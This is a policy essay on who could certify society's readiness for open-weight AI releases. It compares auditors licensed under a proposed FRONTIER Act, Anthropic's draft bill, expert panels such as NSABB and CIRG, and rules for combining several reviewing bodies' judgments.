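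Other standards cover the defenders. A hospital can be certified under ISO/IEC 27001 for its information security, or under ISO 22301 for its plans to keep working through a disruption. But better-prepared hospitals are probably more likely to apply, so counting certificates would overstate the country's readiness. A new ISO standard also typically takes about three years to write, so a standards body could write lasting criteria, such as how often to test backups, but not criteria for a particular model.

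### Independent verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would give private auditors a larger role in overseeing AI developers. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods would keep up with the technology. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

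Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an IVO. The requirement would cover Meta but probably not Thinking Machines or Z.ai.

The developer would have to "retain" the IVO, which presumably means choosing and paying it. The bill doesn't specify how they would set the fee. It has clearer payment rules for a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety plan. The developer may pay for that audit, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

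At least every six months, the IVO would report on the developer's safety plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards. A senior IVO official would sign the report, and the IVO would send it to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften it first. The IVO would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

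That definition could miss a great deal of harm. In the first year of the hypothetical hospital case, 126 hospitals suffer long outages. If each outage comes from a separate attack that costs $10 million, the total is $1.26 billion, but no single attack meets the definition unless it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

To apply the test properly, an IVO would also need to know something about society's readiness, because the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on defences outside the model. The bill entitles it to access the developer's records, staff and systems, but not those of a hospital or a DNA supplier.

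### The 72-hour report and emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The secretary must publish it, with redactions where necessary. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

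An order would cover modified versions of the model and bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer violate the order. Like an export-control order, it would have to be issued before the weights were online. A developer that published the weights of an existing closed model would have to release a report on the change, but could do so the same day. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time if it knew the release was coming.

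The bill has had a slow start. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In September, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

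A revised version of the FRONTIER Act had appeared by early December, so some of the July terms may have changed. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats then take the majority. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, wants the new Congress to act.

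### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

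The evaluators would not need a licence. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that they could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Hashim also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

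After the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, and a court hearing would protect developers from an arbitrary order. But a hearing takes time, and a developer could publish its weights while Commerce prepared its case. For open weights, the law would need to make the developer wait until the court had ruled.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft put the company's policy ideas into legislative language and had been shared with a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has promised to rewrite the part that would override state AI laws. The bill was still a discussion draft in October.

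### Scheduled releases in return for antitrust protection

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (23 October 2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, starts from the opposite concern, that American companies release too few open-weight models. AI companies want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. The institute would grant this exemption to companies that agreed to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk evaluations. Congress would have to pass a law to carry out the plan.

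A schedule would give hospitals a deadline to prepare for, but it would also pressure evaluators to finish in time and approve the model.

An evaluator that depends on a company for work could also have a reason to be too strict, rather than too lenient. The Manhattan Institute points out that the leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear that competitors will copy them. If a company kept its antitrust protection when a model failed its evaluation, it might prefer the model to fail.

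### How much could an auditor find out about a developer?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper audits than developers now allow. Auditors would see the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and would interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

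The proposal's four levels of assurance describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. Level 1 matches the best current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors get more confidential information and look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

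Brundage and colleagues would keep auditors independent by requiring them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body, with standards approved by government, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that already test or certify products, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would probably gain business from the plan.

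They also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. For an open-weight model, an expiry date would be useful only before release. For example, a certificate based on hospitals' patch records from June could lapse if the developer had not released the model by September.

Even a level 4 audit would cover only the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that evaluators still struggle to design tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and to predict how people will misuse a system in different settings. An auditor with complete access to the company would still face both problems.

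### What happens when the company being judged pays?

Until about 1970, investors paid for most credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Rating agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so economists could later compare their ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to similar levels.

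The conflict became much more damaging when banks started packaging thousands of home loans into securities. A few large banks brought the agencies a lot of this business and could take it elsewhere. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had also relied on models that assumed house prices would not fall sharply across the whole country, and independence from the banks would not have fixed that mistake. An independent auditor could be just as wrong about attacks on hospitals.

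Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But when Fitch, a third credit rating agency, gained business from the other two, their ratings rose and predicted defaults less well. Licensing would help by setting a minimum standard, but Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act still lacks truly independent verification.

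### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head said that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year. By then, American air travel had become very safe under this arrangement.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess Boeing's certification work independently. In a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting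 it.

IVOs would be outside companies, so their staff would face less direct pressure than employees whose managers set their pay. But the Commerce Department could still become as dependent on them as the FAA was on Boeing. The department would need its own experts, perhaps from CAISI, to repeat some of the IVOs' tests.

In 2020 Congress banned interference with the Boeing employees and required the FAA to approve them individually. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, for example in decisions about pay.

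### Which remedies have worked?

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The regulator assigned the auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment tested these changes mostly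 together, so it can't show how well pooled funding would work without the repeat measurements.

The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board choose which agencies rate complex securities. The final law required only a study of the plan, and the regulator never adopted it, so nobody knows whether it would have improved ratings.

Inspecting the auditors has also helped. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Researchers found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. This supports the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for a similar body in AI.

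Liability has a worse record. When Congress made it easier to sue rating agencies in 2010, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in the official documents for new securities. Sales of some securities stalled until the regulator suspended the requirement to include a rating. A later study found that the agencies also gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, without becoming more accurate. An AI auditor that victims could easily sue might likewise refuse to assess open-weight models, or fail every one.

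The FRONTIER Act goes to the other extreme by letting victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they can prove wilful misconduct. That would make it easier to find auditors, but a careless one would risk little beyond losing its licence. A fine for each serious error in an inspected report would be a reasonable compromise, because the auditor would face a limited penalty even if no attack happened.

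### Could an auditor check readiness as well?

The Gujarat remedies work better for checking some facts about readiness than for judging a model. A second team can check whether a hospital has installed a patch or can restore its records, but it can't measure whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because that depends on forecasts and on how the assessor values the benefits.

Auditors also wouldn't have to visit every hospital. Suppose they check a random 100 of the 1,000 hospitals in the hypothetical country, and five lack the patch. They could then be 95% confident that between about 2% and 11% of all hospitals lack it. If criminals still attack 200 hospitals a year and a fifth of the victims recover slowly, the forecast is between one and five long outages a year, which is within the accepted limit.

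But the auditors would be relying on someone else's forecast of the number of attacks. If there were 400 attacks, the upper estimate would rise to nine, and the auditors couldn't tell which forecast was right by checking hospitals.

For biological weapons, auditors could send the test orders to DNA suppliers and count what is in a stockpile, but they could not verify how quickly a factory would produce a vaccine for an unknown disease.

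The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract part of its work to specialists, so it could hire people who understand hospital networks. Congress would have to give them access to hospitals and suppliers, and protect the results from attackers. It should also ensure that the developer has no role in hiring the auditors. The bill would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A similar fee, owed regardless of what the auditors found, could pay for assigned teams and repeat checks.

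With those changes, auditors could also assess readiness, provided they certify only what they have checked, such as the share of hospitals that have installed a patch. A public body would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable and answer for the decision to release. Like the hospitals' rehearsals, the audits would have to run all year, whether or not a developer had announced a release.

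## Could an independent panel of experts and affected groups do it?

An auditor can count the hospitals running unpatched software, but the count is of little use without someone else's forecast of how many attacks a model will cause. A panel could bring together people who understand each step of the judgment. It could also include people whom the other candidate certifiers leave out, such as hospital patients. Patients never agreed to the risk of their hospital going offline and earn nothing from the model, so they have a claim to be heard, whatever they know about AI.

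Whoever sets up a panel has to decide who appoints the members, what kinds of people sit on it, and whether people with a financial stake can vote, only answer questions, or not take part. The panel might have the power to demand evidence, or it might have to work with what the developer offers. It could vote or seek consensus, and its conclusion could bind the developer or only advise an official.

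Four existing panels handle these choices differently. In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assessed an AI company's findings about encryption. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. A WHO committee reviews research on the smallpox virus, and a large group of experts produces the *International AI Safety Report*.

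| | CIRG | NSABB | WHO smallpox committee | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Not stated | US health secretary | WHO | Governments nominate an advisory panel |
| Who sits | 21 cryptographers | Scientists, health and security specialists | Scientists and health specialists from several regions | More than 100 experts |
| Evidence | Results that Anthropic shared | In 2012, unpublished papers and a classified briefing | Research proposals and results | Existing research |
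| How it concludes | Joint statement | Vote | Recommendations | Writers settle the text after outside review |
| Effect | Advice to anyone | Advice to government | Advice to WHO, whose member states decide | No policy recommendations |

None of the four gives the public much of a role, though civil society groups review drafts of the AI report.

### Two weeks to assess a threat to encryption

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent several cryptographers results that one of its models had found. The most prominent was a new attack on lattice-based encryption. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, and two US standards for resisting future quantum computers rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses one of these standards, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers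 say*.

The panel published its conclusions on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against these standards, the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than known attacks. The attack gains its advantage as a system's components get larger, but the standards add security by using more components of the same fixed size. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack and left open whether an improved version would threaten real systems. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards and to make each encryption system easy to replace.

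Working out what attack a new capability makes possible is one step in judging readiness. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that a computer-checked proof doesn't answer that question. CIRG could work quickly because it only had to compare an attack with published standards, and its members used AI models to help estimate the cost. A panel that needed patch records from a thousand hospitals would take longer.

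The group's independence is harder to judge. CIRG says its members serve in a personal capacity, but doesn't say who chose them. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee announced the group and said it did not belong to the company. Two members had co-written a 2012 paper defending the security of ring-LWE, one of the problems the new attack concerns. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) disputes that paper's argument. The best-qualified experts therefore had reputations at stake, although CIRG urged standards bodies to add systems with different designs.

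The panel, CIRG, got its evidence from Anthropic. It relayed the company's statement that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers, and asked AI companies to share what they had tried and how much effort they had made. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes that week's official warnings about encryption to further discoveries that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published. CIRG's statement could therefore be entirely correct and still not settle how safe people's encryption was. A panel on open weights would need the power to demand a developer's unpublished results.

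Knodel also notes that announcing the group added to the rumours it was meant to calm. If a government convened a panel only when a dangerous model was on its way, attackers might infer that one was coming. A permanent panel that met regularly would reveal less.

### Why a biosecurity board reversed its advice on bird flu

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. Once a journal had published the details, nobody could take them back, as with released model weights.

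That December, NSABB voted unanimously to recommend that the journals leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The board could only advise; *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that it had no legal authority over publication.

The board wanted the missing details shared privately with researchers who had a good reason to see them. But experts whom WHO convened in February concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for this, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). When the board met again in late March to consider revised papers, private sharing was no longer practical. The members approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and voted 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish after some clarifications.

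NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on both sides. The majority thought that Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, but the minority disagreed. The majority expected the research to help officials watch for dangerous strains, while the minority doubted that existing surveillance systems could use it soon. The majority also had a reasonable fear that withholding the research would damage international cooperation, though virologists have no special expertise in diplomacy.

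Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that the choice of agenda and speakers was "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. Osterholm headed CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota research centre whose news service reported the complaint. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) denied the charge, saying that the board's task was to judge the revised papers and that the extra flu experts were there to inform the discussion (CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*).

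NIH had funded both studies and its staff organised the meeting, so even a fair agenda would have looked suspicious. A panel on open weights should choose its own witnesses and frame its own questions.

The health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and both papers were published by the end of June. The review had taken about five months, roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It also did not produce a lasting standard. In 2014 there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research, according to *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014).

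### Smallpox research, where experts advise and governments decide

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but one laboratory in the United States and another in Russia kept the virus. WHO's member states planned to have these stocks destroyed by the end of June 1999. That May they postponed the destruction so that research could continue, and WHO set up a committee to advise on which work still needed live virus.

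The committee judges whether a proposed drug or test requires the virus. The member states then decide whether the research is worth the risk of keeping the virus. In 2013, most committee members thought that work on vaccines and diagnostic tests no longer required live virus, but that drug development did. The member states' last deadline for destroying the virus was 2002, and they have not agreed on another.

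Scientists who study smallpox have an interest in concluding that the research should continue. In 2007 WHO's member states asked it to ensure that the committee's members had no conflicts of interest, and WHO later had specialists from outside the field review the research. A panel on open weights could use the same check, for example by asking statisticians with no ties to AI companies to examine its forecasts.

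When a panel cannot agree, the status quo continues. The remaining smallpox virus, for example, stays in freezers while governments argue about whether to destroy it. If a panel on open weights deadlocked, the weights would stay private, which is easier to correct than a mistaken release. However, hospitals that needed the model for defence would have to wait, and a developer elsewhere might publish an equivalent in the meantime.

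The smallpox committee has also had to deal with events outside its control. In 2016 a Canadian scientist told it that his team had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail.

### A panel that never has to decide

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February, 13 months after the first. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, where most leading closed models come from.

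The report's writers have full discretion over the text, and the advisory panel gives technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the report, and AISI provides part of the secretariat. These ties matter less because the report recommends no policies and nobody needs its approval to release a model. If it could stop a release, governments would have stronger reasons to nominate loyal members, and companies would have more to gain by disputing inconvenient findings.

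A certifier could use such a report as a shared account of the evidence, including its finding that measures to build resilience remain largely untested. But a report that comes out about once a year cannot keep up with individual models.

### What a panel could approve besides full release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose release tiers that would give a panel more choices than publishing or withholding a model. Most models could remain open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let vetted researchers download it, much as researchers get sensitive records from medical databases. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. The developer would keep a model private if it could not be released safely.

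The H5N1 board had no workable middle tier because nobody had built one in time. A government that wanted tiers for AI would need to set up the vetting and the sandboxes before a developer asked for a decision. With vetted downloads, one careless or dishonest researcher could also release the weights to everyone, a risk that sandboxes mostly avoid.

The proposal assigns responsibility to three groups:

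- Builders and enablers, such as developers, funders and open-source communities, develop safeguards and provide the models and platforms.
- Evaluators and standard-setters, such as AI institutes and biosecurity specialists, assess models and define risk thresholds.
- Implementers and enforcers, such as governments and security agencies, regulate use and invest in society's defences.

The proposal does not say who would assign a particular model to a tier, or who would be accountable for a wrong assignment. Members of the public appear in it mainly as people to educate and protect. A panel with seats for affected groups would give them a larger role, but it would also need a clear rule about who signs the decision.

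### Which members should answer which question?

In the hypothetical hospital case, how many long outages would follow a release is a factual question, even if nobody can forecast the number well. Whether five a year is acceptable is a question of values, and knowing how computer networks fail does not give an engineer special authority to answer it.

Security engineers, clinicians and statisticians are qualified to estimate the remaining harm. Patients and hospital staff have a stronger claim to a say in how much harm is acceptable, because they would bear it. They may also know relevant facts, such as whether a ward has ever practised working without computers. The developer knows the most about the model but has a stake in both answers, so it should give evidence but not vote.

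The choice of experts can affect a panel's factual conclusions. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 studies of AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by RAND. Both found that making such weapons still required considerable human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised biological design tools, while RAND tested general-purpose models and gave a more urgent warning. A panel with specialists in only one of these areas might miss risks from the other.

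The two questions are also hard to separate when the evidence is uncertain. NSABB favoured publication by default, unless people could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm soon or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. If the authors had needed to show that publication was safe, the same 18 members might have voted differently on the same evidence. The default was a value judgment, and most of the members who applied it worked in fields that depend on publishing.

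If a panel on open weights forecast between one and nine outages and the limit was five, it could not tell whether the release would stay below the limit. Someone would have to decide in advance whether the developer must show that the harm will stay below the limit or the panel must show that it won't. Elected officials are better placed than engineers to make that rule.

People without scientific training can contribute to such decisions. In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that moved genes between species, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the work. The city appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, a structural engineer and a businessman who sold heating oil. The board questioned scientists on both sides for about four months, then recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter safeguards than federal guidelines required.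 The council put most of the board's recommendations into law.

That board had an easier job in one respect, because the people most exposed lived near the laboratory and the city could represent them. An open-weight model could harm people in any country, so no panel could include everyone at risk.

### Can a panel resist the people who fund and lobby it?

AI companies employ or fund many of the people who understand their models, so excluding everyone with a connection might leave too few experts. In its reviews of what causes cancer, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, lets specialists with a conflict of interest share their knowledge but not draft the conclusions or take part in the final evaluation. A panel on open weights could hear from company staff in the same way and publish every member's sources of income.

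Affected groups can have conflicts of interest too. In November 2020, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of its 11 members voted against treating the company's one successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The Alzheimer's Association, which had received money from the drug's maker, campaigned for approval. The agency approved the drug the following June, and three panel members resigned.

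A hospital association that counts an AI company among its sponsors could face similar pressure. Governments could instead fill some seats with patients and hospital workers chosen by lottery, as courts choose jurors, and let the associations give evidence. These members would need pay and time to learn the subject, and a persuasive expert could still sway them. But a company would find it harder to win them over in advance, because it wouldn't know who would be chosen.

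### Who answers when a panel is wrong?

If 12 members approve a release and six oppose it, no single member is clearly responsible for a disaster that follows. The members probably have other jobs and would lose little if the panel closed. Publishing each member's vote and reasons would give them more to lose, though it might also make them vote too cautiously. The *International AI Safety Report* names its chair, Yoshua Bengio, as ultimately responsible for it, so critics at least know whom to address.

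An official could instead decide after hearing the panel and explain in writing any departure from its advice. The public could then hold a named person responsible. This would make the official the certifier and the panel an adviser, which the official could overrule as the drug regulator overruled its advisers on aducanumab.

Secret evidence weakens accountability further. Osterholm called the security briefing for the H5N1 board "incomplete" and "useless", according to 660 CityNews' *no attempt to steer biosecurity boards decision on bird flu studies nih* (2012), but outsiders could not check his claim because the briefing was classified. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that AI institutes work with security agencies and turn sensitive findings into guidance that others can use. Panel members would then have to trust the institute's summary. The government could give a few members security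 clearances so they could read the original evidence and tell the others whether the summary was fair.

Most of this secrecy concerns the facts. Patients and hospital staff can discuss in public whether five long outages a year are too many without learning which hospitals are easiest to attack. They can also have this discussion before any developer applies, so the experts would have less to settle once one does.

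## How would separate judgments be combined into one release decision?

None of the candidates could judge every field well, so a certifier would probably have to combine several partial judgments. An AI institute might report what a model can do, while other bodies report on hospitals, vaccines or fraud. The certifier would then need a rule for turning these reports into a single yes or no. Even if the reports stay the same, the choice of rule changes how often the certifier wrongly approves or wrongly refuses a release.

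### Must every body approve?

In a hypothetical country, five bodies each judge one field: hospital networks, power and water, biological weapons, chemical weapons, and fraud. Each body is wrong about its field 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. The government could require all five to approve a release, or it could accept approval from any four.

If all five fields are ready, each body approves with probability 0.9. The chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the first rule wrongly withholds the weights in 41% of cases. The second rule also permits release when exactly one body refuses, which has a probability of 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.33. This raises the total chance of approval to 0.92, so the second rule wrongly withholds the weights in 8% of cases.

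Now suppose one field is unready. Under the first rule, a wrong certificate requires that field's body to approve by mistake while the other four approve correctly. The probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%. The second rule adds two more ways to go wrong:

- The unready field's body correctly refuses, but the other four approve: 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or 59%.
- The unready field's body wrongly approves, and one of the other four wrongly refuses: 0.1 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 3%.

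Together the three routes produce a wrong certificate in 69% of cases. In most of those cases, the body that examined the problem gave the right answer, but four bodies that had examined something else outvoted it. Majority voting works well when several people estimate the same thing, but these bodies answer different questions.

Requiring all five to approve is therefore much safer, but it blocks many releases that would have been fine. More accurate bodies would reduce both kinds of error. If each erred 2% of the time, this rule would wrongly withhold in 10% of cases and wrongly certify in 2%. The certifier could also leave out fields where the model has no unusual ability. If that left two bodies, each erring 10% of the time, wrongful withholding would fall to 19%.

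### When one failure is much worse than the others

A vote gives fraud and biological weapons equal weight, although a mistake about a pandemic could kill millions. The government could give the body assessing biological weapons a veto and require approval from any three of the other four. The table compares this rule with the first two, using the original 10% error rate.

| Rule | All fields ready: wrongly withholds | Only biology unready: wrongly certifies | Only one other field unready: wrongly certifies |
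|---|---|---|---|
| All five approve | 41% | 7% | 7% |
| Any four approve | 8% | 69% | 69% |
| Biology and any three others approve | 15% | 9% | 68% |

The veto gives most of the protection against a biological disaster with about a third as many wrongful refusals. But the country would still have a 68% chance of overlooking a correct warning about its hospitals or power grid. The country should give a veto to every field where a failure would be intolerable, and let the certifier accept a known weakness in the rest.

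The figures also assume that the bodies make mistakes independently, but all five would probably start from the same report on what the model can do. If that report badly understated the model's abilities, all five fields might be unready at once. If each body independently missed this 10% of the time, all five would miss it in one case in 100,000, but if they all copied a report that was wrong 10% of the time, they would all miss it in one case in ten.

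Shared errors can also make the process look better than it is. If all five fields are ready and the bodies always err together, the first rule wrongly withholds in 10% of cases instead of 41%. Developers would see fewer refusals and might conclude that the bodies had become more accurate. A second team that tested the model with its own methods would be a better safeguard than a sixth body relying on the first team's report.

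Whoever signs the certificate should also check whether two bodies are counting on the same resource. The body assessing hospitals might assume that emergency staff will keep wards running during a cyberattack, while the body assessing biological risks assigns the same staff to an outbreak.

### Who has to prove what?

Sometimes a body will not be able to tell whether its field is ready. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for release in such cases. Under its proposal, powerful open models would be permitted by default, and a model would be restricted only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. Evidence for a restriction would have to meet a minimum level of confidence. Some supporters of open models also worry that a readiness condition would become a permanent veto, since no society is ever completely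 prepared.

The essay's factual premise in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, has not held up well. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing.

More recent experience gives the default some support. Lambert argued in the autumn that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's hacking index, at 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview. A month is a short test, and serious flaws began to surface in large numbers soon after Lambert first made the argument. The test also doesn't cover biological risks, where a single attack could outweigh years without one.

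The burden of proof changes the error rates in the five-body example. Suppose each body refuses when in doubt, and so wrongly refuses 20% of the time but wrongly approves only 2%. If all five must approve, they wrongly withhold certification in 67% of cases when every field is ready, and wrongly certify in under 1% of cases when one field isn't. If the bodies instead approve when in doubt, and the two error rates swap, they wrongly withhold certification in 10% of cases and wrongly certify in 18%. Requiring unanimous approval is already a precaution, and a government that also wants a presumption against release should understand that it is adding a second.

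A developer can prove claims about its own model, but it has no right to see hospitals' software patching records. If it had to prove that hospitals were ready, any hospital association could block the release by refusing to cooperate. The developer and public bodies could instead share the burden of proof. The developer would have to show what its model can do without safeguards and whether people can already download something equivalent. Public bodies would have to show whether defences were adequate, starting from a presumption for or against release that could differ by field. A presumption of release might be tolerable for fraud, where harm shows up quickly in bank records, but hardly for a contagious pathogen.

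### What happens when a deadline passes

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the government could make the review compulsory once the tests proved reliable.

Thirty days may be enough to test a model, but it would be tight for five bodies with different data to collect. If each independently has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 59%. As with a single institute, a missed deadline should count as neither approval nor refusal.

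Khan's time-limited extension would give a late body more time. When the extension ended, the certifier would have to decide on the evidence available and state publicly which field lacked a finished judgment. The presumption for that field would then determine the outcome. If rehearsals and audits ran all year, only the model tests would have to fit into the 30 days.

### How narrowly to name the capability, and when the certificate expires

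A certificate that covers "hacking" is too vague to check. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its results varied widely by task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was tested on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20. But K3 got through an entire simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

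If the certificate named only the first task, K3 would look harmless. The second result suggests that K3 can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself once it has initial access. A useful certificate would name the target and the attacker's resources, for example "taking over a hospital network that lacks current patches, with $10,000 of computing". A certificate for one flaw would be out of date as soon as someone found another.

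The certificate should identify the exact file of weights, so that the developer can't release an improved version under the old approval. It also needs an expiry date, because developers often announce weights before publishing them. Moonshot, for example, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

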